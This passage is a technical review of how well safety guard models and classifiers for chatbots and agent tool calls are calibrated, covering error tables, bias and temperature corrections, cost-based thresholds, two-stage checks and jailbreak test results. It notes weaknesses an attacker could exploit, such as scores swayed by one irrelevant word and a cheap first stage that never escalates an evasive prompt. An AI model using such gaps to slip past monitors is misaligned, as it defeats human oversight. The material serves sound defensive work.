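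They also stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives rose similarly. But a false positive is a harmless item whose final score is above 0.5, so selecting cases by their final score makes a rise likely. An average over all harmless items would be a fairer test. The comparison of recall with and without reasoning does not have this problem.

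Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, used the same dataset and got a similar result at the strict limit, with 10.1% recall for a reasoning guard and 44.8% for a small classifier that outputs only a label. The two models also differ in architecture. In a more controlled comparison, Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning, and the average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. This conflicts with the accuracy gain that Chegini and colleagues report, perhaps because their model was larger.

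*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of the scores from a guard that also reads images were at zero or one. Rounding may explain part of this. The experiments used a number format that stores anything above about 0.998 as 1, and if the software also computed the probabilities in that format, many different scores would have become ties. Recording the logit difference at higher precision would preserve the order, though nobody has shown that the order among such extreme scores is informative.

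Running the guard several times may not help much either. When Na had this guard regenerate its reasoning for the same text, two runs gave different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases. Its F1 on text replies was 78.8%, so it made errors much more often than that. Most of those errors must recur in every run, so an operator who looked for disagreement between runs would miss them.

Na's own guard compares a vector for the whole exchange with learned examples of safe and harmful content, without using a label token. Its ECE was 4.3%. When it set aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This suggests a guard can provide useful confidence estimates without reasoning, but Na compared it with only one reasoning guard, which was built on a different model.

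Reasoning can lower the ECE without making the scores more moderate. The reasoning model in Hu's table has an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for Llama 3.1, the model it came from. If all the error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 92.4% for the reasoning model and 90.4% for Llama 3.1. On that assumption, confidence barely changed, while accuracy rose by 28 points. The reasoning model also separates its errors less well than Qwen2.5 7B does (0.121 against 0.096), even though it is more accurate and has a much lower ECE. Reasoning can thus improve average calibration while the scores still rank errors poorly, which may be why earlier studies disagree. In a review of those studies, Chegini and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which reasoning improved calibration and another in which reasoning models were often overconfident, sometimes more so after longer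 reasoning.

### Entropy in guards for tool calls

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, measured entropy in guard models that check an agent's tool calls. Entropy describes how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over all tokens

Two labels at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06.

Guard models had much lower entropy than general-purpose models on the same tool calls. Two of the guards, ShieldAgent and the team's own TS-Guard, started from Qwen2.5 7B. ShieldAgent had low entropy throughout its output. TS-Guard's entropy was low mainly at the token that gives the final judgment, and higher during the reasoning before it.

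TS-Guard was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls by a third if its safety rating is wrong. This is similar to the reward in the calculation above, which favours certainty in the final label. But supervised fine-tuning on worked examples also reduced the average entropy of Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.74 to 0.61. Mou and colleagues' comparison does not separate the effects of reasoning and training.

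A guard that is always right should be certain, so low entropy is not necessarily a fault. The measurements show that the verdicts put most of their probability on one label, but not whether that confidence is justified.

Mou and colleagues also tracked the entropy of an agent's own output. Without a guard, entropy fell steadily even as the agent took potentially harmful actions, and feedback from TS-Guard raised it. They describe this feedback as calibrating the agent, although higher entropy alone does not make probabilities more accurate. The fall in entropy matters for any check that reads the agent's own distribution, because the agent may be confident in a wrong action.

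### How well guard models are calibrated

The main study of guard models is still by Liu and colleagues and covers nine models and 12 test sets. The table shows each model's average ECE on seven sets of prompts and four sets of replies, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The averages leave out the twelfth set, which contains jailbreak attacks. The Aegis guards are NVIDIA's versions of Llama Guard, one stricter than the other. The last three models in the table judge only replies.

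| Guard model | ECE on prompts | ECE on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2–34.7) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7% (8.0–50.5) | 26.1% (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0% (8.2–59.4) | 19.4% (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
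| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | – | 28.0% (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral | – | 17.8% (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |

Even the lowest average expected calibration errors (ECE), 14.4% for WildGuard on prompts and 11.4% for MD-Judge on replies, are poor. The variation may matter more to an operator, because the same guard can have an ECE of 9% on one kind of prompt and 68% on another.

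On the WildGuardMix prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, but in their appendix they exempt both Aegis guards and MD-Judge.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Liu and colleagues grouped 540 replies to jailbreak attacks by source model and found that the ECE of Llama Guard 2 was 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 replies, spread over several bins, so chance accounts for part of every figure. Differences this large are probably real, but a gap of five or ten points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

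On replies from GPT-4 to the same attacks, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%. The attacks mostly failed against GPT-4 and produced clear refusals, which are easy to judge. An operator who measures calibration only on replies from a model that refuses most attacks could therefore find a low ECE that does not hold when an attack works.

### Blank inputs and the word "unsafe"

Liu and colleagues also gave the guards inputs with almost no content. The table shows the probability of "safe" when the user's prompt was a single space and when it was only the word "unsafe".

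| Guard model | Space | "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

A blank message breaks no rule, so 99.5% "safe" is a sensible answer. The stricter Aegis guard gives a blank message a 70.6% chance of being unsafe, so it is strongly biased toward that label. The single word is harmless too, yet it moved Llama Guard from fairly confident in "safe" to fairly confident in "unsafe". The verdicts of Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard did not change. An attacker or an ordinary user could therefore change some scores a lot with a word irrelevant to the policy.

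In another test, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every reply with a space, and asked the three Llama Guard models to judge the reply. Since every reply was blank, the prompt should not have affected the score. But Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The score for a reply therefore depends partly on the request, and a guard of this kind will tend to assign too high a probability of "unsafe" to refusals of harmful requests.

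### When overconfidence cannot explain the error

Liu and colleagues single out WildGuard's result on jailbreak prompts, an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%, as a reason to doubt its reliability. Overconfidence cannot account for most of that ECE. Let TP be the share of prompts that the guard correctly flags and E the share it gets wrong. Then

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + E)

For a given F1, E is largest when every correct verdict is a flag, so that TP = 1 − E. Setting F1 to 0.928 gives

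0.928 = 2(1 − E) / (2 − E), so E = 0.134

WildGuard's accuracy is therefore at least 86.6%. Even with 100% confidence in every verdict, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by at most 13.4 points, so overconfidence can account for no more than 13.4 of the 34.9 points of ECE. At least 21.5 points must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that are right more often than their confidence implies. If both published figures are correct, WildGuard's average confidence in its correct verdicts is at most about 75%.

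One of the figures may be wrong. The appendix repeats WildGuard's 34.9%, but the average printed below it, 54.0%, covers only the other five guards. Including WildGuard would lower it to 50.8%. This looks like a mistake in assembling the table, and it is a reason to recompute the result from the published code before relying on it.

But other figures in the study make underconfidence plausible. HarmBench's plain prompts are all harmful, so a guard's error rate on them is its miss rate. Llama Guard 2 missed 11.3% of them and had an ECE of 30.3%, so at least 19 points of the ECE cannot come from overconfidence. Llama Guard missed 13.0% of SimpleSafetyTests, another set of harmful prompts, and had an ECE of 32.6%, of which at least 19.6 points cannot come from overconfidence.

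The simplest explanation is that these guards are biased towards answering "safe". They would then be overconfident when they let a harmful prompt through and underconfident when they catch one. The error rates are consistent with this, since the three Llama Guard models miss harmful items more often than they flag harmless ones on almost every test set that has both kinds. If this explanation is right, calling these guards overconfident is incomplete, and making all their scores less extreme would not remove the bias.

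### Newer guard models

No later study runs all of Liu and colleagues' tests on the guard models of 2025 and 2026, but several cover some of them. Hu tested four dedicated guards on the same items as the general-purpose models. The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories they were built for.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports ECE on BeaverTails before and after a training method for semantic robustness. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 22.9% to 24.9%, depending on the variant. The method reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, which implies a starting ECE between 35% and 41% for this model. That is not far from the 32.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model and dataset. Granite Guardian, another family of guard models, was relatively well calibrated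 before the training.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard among the strongest classifiers in its tests but finds their confidence less reliable. Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but also a high ECE, and it made many errors at a confidence above 90%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. It compares how well the text fits each class, rather than asking for a verdict and scoring the label token.

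## Correcting the score and choosing a threshold

If a guard model's errors follow a pattern, an operator can correct its scores without retraining it. The usual corrections change the logit difference d ("unsafe" minus "safe") before it becomes a score:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b) / T))

The bias b is the model's preference for one label regardless of the text under review. Contextual calibration estimates b from empty inputs, and batch calibration estimates it from unlabelled cases. Temperature scaling leaves b at 0 and fits the temperature T to labelled cases.

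The command from earlier has a logit difference of 1.7 and a score of 0.85. If the guard model's logit difference on empty inputs is −1.2, the model is biased towards "safe", and subtracting −1.2 raises the command's difference to 2.9 and its score to about 0.95. Without this correction, a temperature of 2 lowers the difference to 0.85 and the score to about 0.70. The table adds two other commands.

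| Logit difference | Original score | Bias of −1.2 removed | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Temperature scaling divides d by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so the chosen label stays the same. Subtracting a bias can change the sign, and here it changes the second command's label from "safe" to "unsafe".

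Neither correction changes the order of the three commands, so the area under the curve and the available trade-offs between recall and false alarms stay the same. Guards such as ShieldGemma are an exception because they score each type of harm with a separate question and take the highest score. Each question can have its own bias, so correcting them one by one can change which text ranks highest.

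### Estimating the bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration to make GPT-3 less sensitive to the wording of its prompts. In one experiment, reordering the four examples in a prompt raised accuracy on movie reviews from 54% to 93%. With another prompt, GPT-3 gave the meaningless review "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

The method divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the empty input. If GPT-3 rates a review 60% positive, dividing 0.60 by 0.618 gives 0.97 for "Positive", and dividing 0.40 by 0.382 gives 1.05 for "Negative", so the verdict changes to negative. With two labels, this is equivalent to subtracting b from the logit difference.

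Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs and improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They aimed to pick the right label more often, which they distinguish from matching confidence to accuracy, so the method isn't guaranteed to lower ECE.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the empty input with real cases. The software averages each label's probability over a batch and treats the average as the bias. If "unsafe" averages 0.2, b is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, so the correction adds 1.39 to every logit difference. In the paper's tests on language tasks, about ten unlabelled cases were enough for good results.

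Batch calibration works if the two labels are about equally common. If only 5% of messages break the policy, a well-calibrated guard should give "unsafe" an average probability of 0.05. Batch calibration would treat that correct average as a bias and raise a score of 0.05 to 0.5.

With some labelled cases, an operator can instead learn how much of the bias to subtract, where 0 means none and 1 means all. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, learning this amount raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. The ProbeLogits method for agent actions has a similar setting for the strength of the correction.

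### Fitting a temperature

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper, popularized temperature scaling and found that it was often the most effective method, despite being the simplest. The operator chooses the temperature T that gives the correct labels the highest average log probability on a set of labelled cases. For instance, if a guard has a confidence of 0.9 on each of ten cases and gets seven right, the best temperature is 2.6, which lowers its confidence to 0.7.

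If the guard gets all ten right, the fit fails because lowering the temperature keeps improving the result, so the best T is zero and every score becomes 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, warn that this can happen when the labelled set is too small, and suggest keeping T at or above 1. Fitting only on replies from a model that refuses nearly every attack could cause the same problem.

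Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the winning label. Platt scaling, an older method, fits both b and T to labelled data. It can therefore correct a preference for one label as well as overconfidence, but it can also change the winning label.

Hu fitted temperatures to the six general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag benchmark. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. The lower score is reasonable for Llama 3.1, which has 54% accuracy, but the model still flags 85% of harmless items after the correction.

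*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same limitation for two classifiers that detect instructions planted in an AI system's input. Temperature scaling roughly halved their ECE, from 1.1% to 0.5%, but they still blocked the same share of difficult harmless inputs. Raising the threshold would let some of those inputs through, but also any attacks with similar scores. No correction that preserves the order of the scores can separate the two groups.

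### How the corrections work on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested all three corrections on their nine guard models. They used a single space as the empty input, the whole test set as the batch, and XSTest to fit the temperature. The table shows average ECE, with the lowest value for each guard in bold.

| Guard model | Prompts: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Replies: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
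|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | **25.8%** | 29.1% | 22.7% | 19.4% | **19.1%** | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | **20.0%** | 24.1% | 23.2% | **20.5%** | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | **15.4%** | 21.3% | 24.0% | **22.0%** | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | **21.7%** | 29.5% | 26.1% | 24.2% | **19.0%** | 23.3% |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0% | **21.7%** | 21.8% | 28.7% | 19.4% | **18.9%** | 20.0% | 22.1% |
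| WildGuard | 14.4% | **14.0%** | 24.1% | 21.3% | 18.8% | **18.3%** | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 | – | – | – | – | 28.0% | **26.2%** | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8% | **14.6%** | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | **11.4%** | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Contextual calibration lowers expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of the six guards, though by less than three percentage points each time. On replies it raises ECE for seven of the nine, including Llama Guard 3, which goes from 24.0% to 30.6%. Temperature scaling does better on replies, lowering ECE for every guard except MD-Judge. No method helps in every case, and most of the guards are still poorly calibrated after correction.

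The benefit on prompts is also less certain than it looks from the averages. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, so any correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" looks good on them. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of "safe", so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to its logit differences and flags any prompt with an original score above 0.005. WildGuard's ECE drops to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-harmful sets but rises from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation prompts, most of which are harmless. Without the two all-harmful sets, contextual calibration lowers average ECE for only two of the six guards, the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis.

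Those two sets have the opposite effect on batch calibration, which assumes a more even mix of labels. The method raises Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9% on one set and from 8.8% to 23.3% on the other. On the WildGuardMix prompts, 44% of which are harmful, it lowers ECE for five of the six guards. Liu and colleagues also suspect that uneven label mixes explain batch calibration's poor results.

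Temperature scaling works better with labelled data from the same source as the test data. Liu and colleagues fitted new temperatures to 100 items from the WildGuardMix training data. The table compares ECE on the WildGuardMix test items.

| Guard model | Task | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 20.9% |
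| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard | Replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Replies | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 32.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% | 30.3% |

For Llama Guard 2 and 3, contextual calibration still does better on prompts than temperature scaling fitted to similar data. Much of these guards' error probably comes from a bias towards "safe", which temperature scaling cannot remove. Platt scaling on the same 100 items might do better than either correction, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

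Retraining is another option. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that training guard models for semantic robustness calibrated them about as well as temperature scaling did. The simple corrections are still standard baselines, and *UniGuard* (2026) compares against both temperature scaling and contextual calibration.

### Why an empty input misleads

Contextual calibration assumes that an input with no content should get equal probabilities for both labels. That makes sense for movie reviews, since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative. But in a safety check, "safe" is the right answer for a blank message, and the correction treats the model's preference for that label as a bias.

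The assumption causes more trouble when the input has several parts. Zhou and colleagues tested contextual calibration on the task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question. It cut the accuracy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81% to 57%. They suspect that when "N/A" is both the question and the sentence, the model classifies the sentence as an answer because the two texts match.

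A guard that judges replies reads both the user's prompt and the reply. When both are a single space, Llama Guard 3 gives "safe" a probability of 98.8%, so contextual calibration adds 4.4 to every logit difference. But when the prompts were harmful and only the replies were blank, the average probability of "safe" was 16.4%. By that measure the bias is towards "unsafe", and the correction should subtract about 1.6. One number from a blank exchange cannot correct both cases. A blank is probably an even worse substitute for a coding agent's transcript, which may contain pages of files and tool results before the proposed command.

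### A threshold from the costs of errors

With a calibrated score, an operator can calculate the best threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a command breaks the policy, F the cost of blocking a harmless command and M the cost of letting a violation run. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

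expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of allowing = p × M

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. By the same formula, an operator who blocks only above 0.9 is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a missed violation, which few operators would accept if they saw it written down.

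This rule fails when the guard is overconfident. Suppose a temperature of 2 would calibrate the guard, but the operator applies the 0.01 threshold to its raw scores. A command just below the threshold has a logit difference of about −4.6. Dividing by the temperature gives −2.3, so the real probability of a violation is 9%. The expected loss from letting the command run is 0.09 × 99, or about 9, compared with 0.91 for blocking it. To block commands at a real probability of 0.01, the operator would need to set the raw threshold at 0.0001.

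This error disappears at a threshold of 0.5, because temperature does not move a score across 0.5. Overconfidence therefore matters most when false positives are much worse than false negatives, or the reverse, as is usually the case in safety work.

### A threshold from labelled data

An operator can also try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The scores only need to rank the cases well, so a threshold of 0.0001 works as well as one of 0.01. The scikit-learn software library includes a tool for this search, and its documentation gives the example of a lender that loses five times as much by accepting a bad borrower as by rejecting a good one.

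A tuned threshold reflects one judgment of how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, but an agent's mistakes can range from deleting a scratch file to deleting a customer database. If the score is a calibrated probability, the operator can recompute the threshold for each kind of command instead of tuning it on separate labelled cases. Tuning also cannot help when many harmful and harmless cases get the same extreme score, as happens with some guards that reason before giving a verdict.

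The labelled cases must also resemble real traffic. If half of them are violations but real violations are rare, the operator should measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set, then weight both by how common violations are in real traffic.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two threshold rules that don't require the user to weigh missed violations against false alarms. One maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The rule still weights them implicitly, because it treats a percentage point of recall as equal to a percentage point of false-positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 tool calls are violations, a point of recall is one violation and a point of false-positive rate is 999 harmless calls, so the rule treats one missed violation as being as bad as 999 false alarms.

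The other rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case. It misses none of the known cases, but a single mislabelled item can lower the threshold drastically. If the operator has 100 known cases, a new one of the same kind has about a 1% chance of scoring below all of them. A new kind of attack may score below them much more often.

A provider can also choose a threshold based on how many refusals it will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This method requires no labelled violations, but it doesn't show how many violations the threshold will catch.

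### When violations are rare

Consider a check with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, applied to traffic in which 0.1% of calls are violations.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 8.7%, so more than nine in ten flagged calls are harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 9.1%.

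Even a calibrated score needs adjusting when violations are rarer in real traffic than in the test set. If the example's 0.85 is accurate on a test set that is half violations, moving to this traffic subtracts ln(999), or 6.9, from the logit difference. The difference falls from 1.7 to −5.2, and the probability of a violation falls to about 0.5%. Even an operator who considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a false alarm should let that command run.

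This is also a large bias correction. Contextual calibration added 1.2 to the same command's logit difference to remove a bias towards "safe", but a strong lean towards "safe" is appropriate in traffic like this.

### Checking in two stages

When violations are rare, one way to raise precision is to run a check that takes little compute on everything, then run a more accurate check only on the cases the first one flags. In the example above, the second check would run on 1,094 calls instead of 100,000. If it also had 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 violations and 10 of the 999 harmless calls. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 90%, while recall would fall from 95% to 90%.

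In practice, the checks tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the real gain is smaller. The second check only reviews what the first flags, so combined recall can't exceed the first check's recall. In Claude Code's auto mode, adding the slower pass led to far fewer false alarms but more misses.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers one run of the second stage. F in the cost formula is therefore small, and the first stage's threshold should be much lower than if that stage blocked calls itself.

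Anthropic studied this design in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested cheap checks for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The second stage was a classifier built from the largest model in the study. They calculated the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. They ignored harmful prompts on the assumption that these are a negligible part of real traffic.

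One of their best first stages was an activation probe that keeps a moving average of its token scores and takes the highest average as its final score. They put its cost at 0.1% of the large classifier's, an illustrative figure because the real costs are confidential. If the probe sent 5% of harmless prompts to the large classifier, the total would be 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the cost of running the large classifier on every prompt. In their tests, the best two-stage checks cut costs by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance.

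Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. However, none of these tests included attackers trying to evade the classifiers, and if the weak first stage wrongly clears an attacker's prompt, the stronger second stage never checks it.

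*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports tests of four systems against such attackers, who were paid to find jailbreaks. Its classifiers check each reply, together with its prompt, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's table, a vulnerability is one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
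|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small and large classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the first two-stage system, a classifier about a third the size of the second checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the second. By the formula above, this takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a more efficient large classifier, so the two-stage design accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

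The last system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those cases it combines the two stages:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Averaging works well here because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers would. The weights also depend on the scale of the logits. If the probe's logits were twice as large for the same evidence, the probe would have too much influence on the average unless its weight were reduced.

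In a month-long trial, the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any exchanges. Of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reached the second stage and 50 (0.05%) were flagged and would have ended in a refusal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report how many of those 50 were violations, so the precision is unknown.

They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described the original system and reported 23.7% extra computation. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In their own table, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the improvement on comparable traffic is much smaller. The two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than either.

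The evidence that the probe-first system is harder to attack than the other two-stage system is weak. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the probe-first system, where the other system's rate would have produced about 1.7. The evidence for the large saving in compute is much stronger. For both two-stage systems, the paid testers found no universal jailbreak, which is one that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But experts outside the paid program found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

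## Checking an agent's actions before they run

ProbeLogits, a check by the independent researcher Daeyeon Son, applies the label-token score to an agent's tool calls. It uses a general-purpose model with no extra training.

*Governed MCP* builds this check into an experimental operating system called Anima OS. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard format for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In addition to the logit check, five other layers test whether the call is well formed, whether the agent may use the tool, whether the agent is making calls too often, whether the text matches known attack patterns, and whether the call breaks one of 12 fixed rules. These five layers and an audit log together take 11 millionths of a second. The logit check takes about a third of a second and is the only layer that uses a language model to judge what the call would do.

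### One tool call through the gate

The check works as follows:

1. At startup, the software confirms that the model has single tokens for a pair of labels, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous" or "Yes" and "No". It then runs seven empty inputs through the model and stores the resulting bias, b.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the software adds the tool's name and arguments to a template that asks, "Is this action dangerous, harmful, or a privacy violation?"
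3. The model processes this text once. The software subtracts the logit of "Safe" from the logit of "Dangerous" to get the difference d.
4. The software corrects d using b and a setting called the calibration strength, α. The logistic function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The software blocks the call if the score is above 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90 it lets the call run and logs a warning, and below 0.70 it lets the call run normally.

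If the model is unavailable, the software blocks every call.

Son gives corrected logit differences for three calls from an earlier round of tests. A command that would overwrite the boot disk with zeros got a difference of 6.2, which gives a score of 0.998. A request to read a user's private login key got 4.8, or 0.992. A shell loop that would hide every file in a website's folder by renaming it got −1.3, or 0.21. The gate allowed the loop, which would have emptied the website.

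*Governed MCP* also gives a simpler rule, under which the gate rejects any call with a corrected difference above 0, or a score above 0.5. The choice of rule matters when applying the test results, because a dangerous call that scores 0.8 counts as caught under this rule but runs under the procedure above.

### What the calibration strength does

Son describes the score as the logit difference "with calibration bias subtracted and scaled by α". This could mean that α multiplies only the bias:

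corrected difference = d − α × b

It could also mean that α multiplies everything:

corrected difference = α × (d − b)

The example command used throughout has a logit difference of 1.7, and the model has a bias of −1.2. The table shows each formula's result for this command. Son's default for α is 0.9.

| α | Score if α multiplies only the bias | Outcome | Score if α multiplies everything | Outcome |
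|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | Warning | 0.50 | Allowed |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | Blocked | 0.81 | Warning |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | Blocked | 0.93 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.95 | Blocked | 0.95 | Blocked |

The name "calibration strength" fits the formula in which α multiplies only the bias, since 0 then means no correction and 1 means full correction. The choice of formula makes little difference when α is near its default, but at α = 0.5 it determines whether the command runs. Anyone reproducing the method should check which formula the code uses.

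If α multiplies only the bias, changing it has the same effect as moving the thresholds. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.6 to every logit difference on this model, which is the same as lowering the blocking threshold from 0.90 to 0.83. Under this formula, a higher α would let more calls through on a model that leans towards "Dangerous" on empty inputs. Son's statement that a higher α is more conservative therefore holds only for models that lean towards "Safe" on those inputs.

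### The test on 101 tool calls

Son wrote 101 tool calls, labelled 37 dangerous and 64 harmless, and ran them through the whole gateway with Qwen2.5 7B as the model. The gateway caught 30 of the dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.789. Blocking all 101 calls would have given an F1 of 0.536.

Son then repeated the test with some layers switched off.

| Layers in use | Dangerous calls caught (of 37) | Harmless calls blocked (of 64) | F1 |
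|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 9 | 0.789 |
| All but the attack-pattern filter | 31 | 9 | 0.805 |
| All but the logit check | 10 | 9 | 0.357 |
| All but the filter and the logit check | 9 | 9 | 0.327 |
| None, every call blocked | 37 | 64 | 0.536 |

F1 drops from 0.789 to 0.357 without the logit check, which is the main evidence that the check matters. The fixed rules alone have a lower F1 than blocking every call, so the drop is large partly because the rules are weak on this test. But the check caught 20 dangerous calls that the rules missed.

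The logit check seems to have added no false alarms. Son does not list the false alarms for the two runs without it, but their F1 scores are possible only if each run had nine, the same number as with the check on. Son attributes these false alarms to the gate's cautious setting, but they more likely come from the fixed rules. If so, the logit check itself is more precise than the headline result suggests.

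In the table, the gateway caught 31 calls without the attack-pattern filter and 30 with it. This is odd because each layer can only block calls, so removing one should never increase the number caught. The layers may interact, or results may vary slightly between runs, but a difference of one call means little here.

The gate caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls, a recall of 81%, but the sample is small and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 66% to 91%. The interval for the false-positive rate of 14% is 8% to 25%. Without the logit check, the interval for recall is 15% to 43%, so the check's contribution is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, chance could easily explain the difference between this gate and another with a recall of 75% or 88%.

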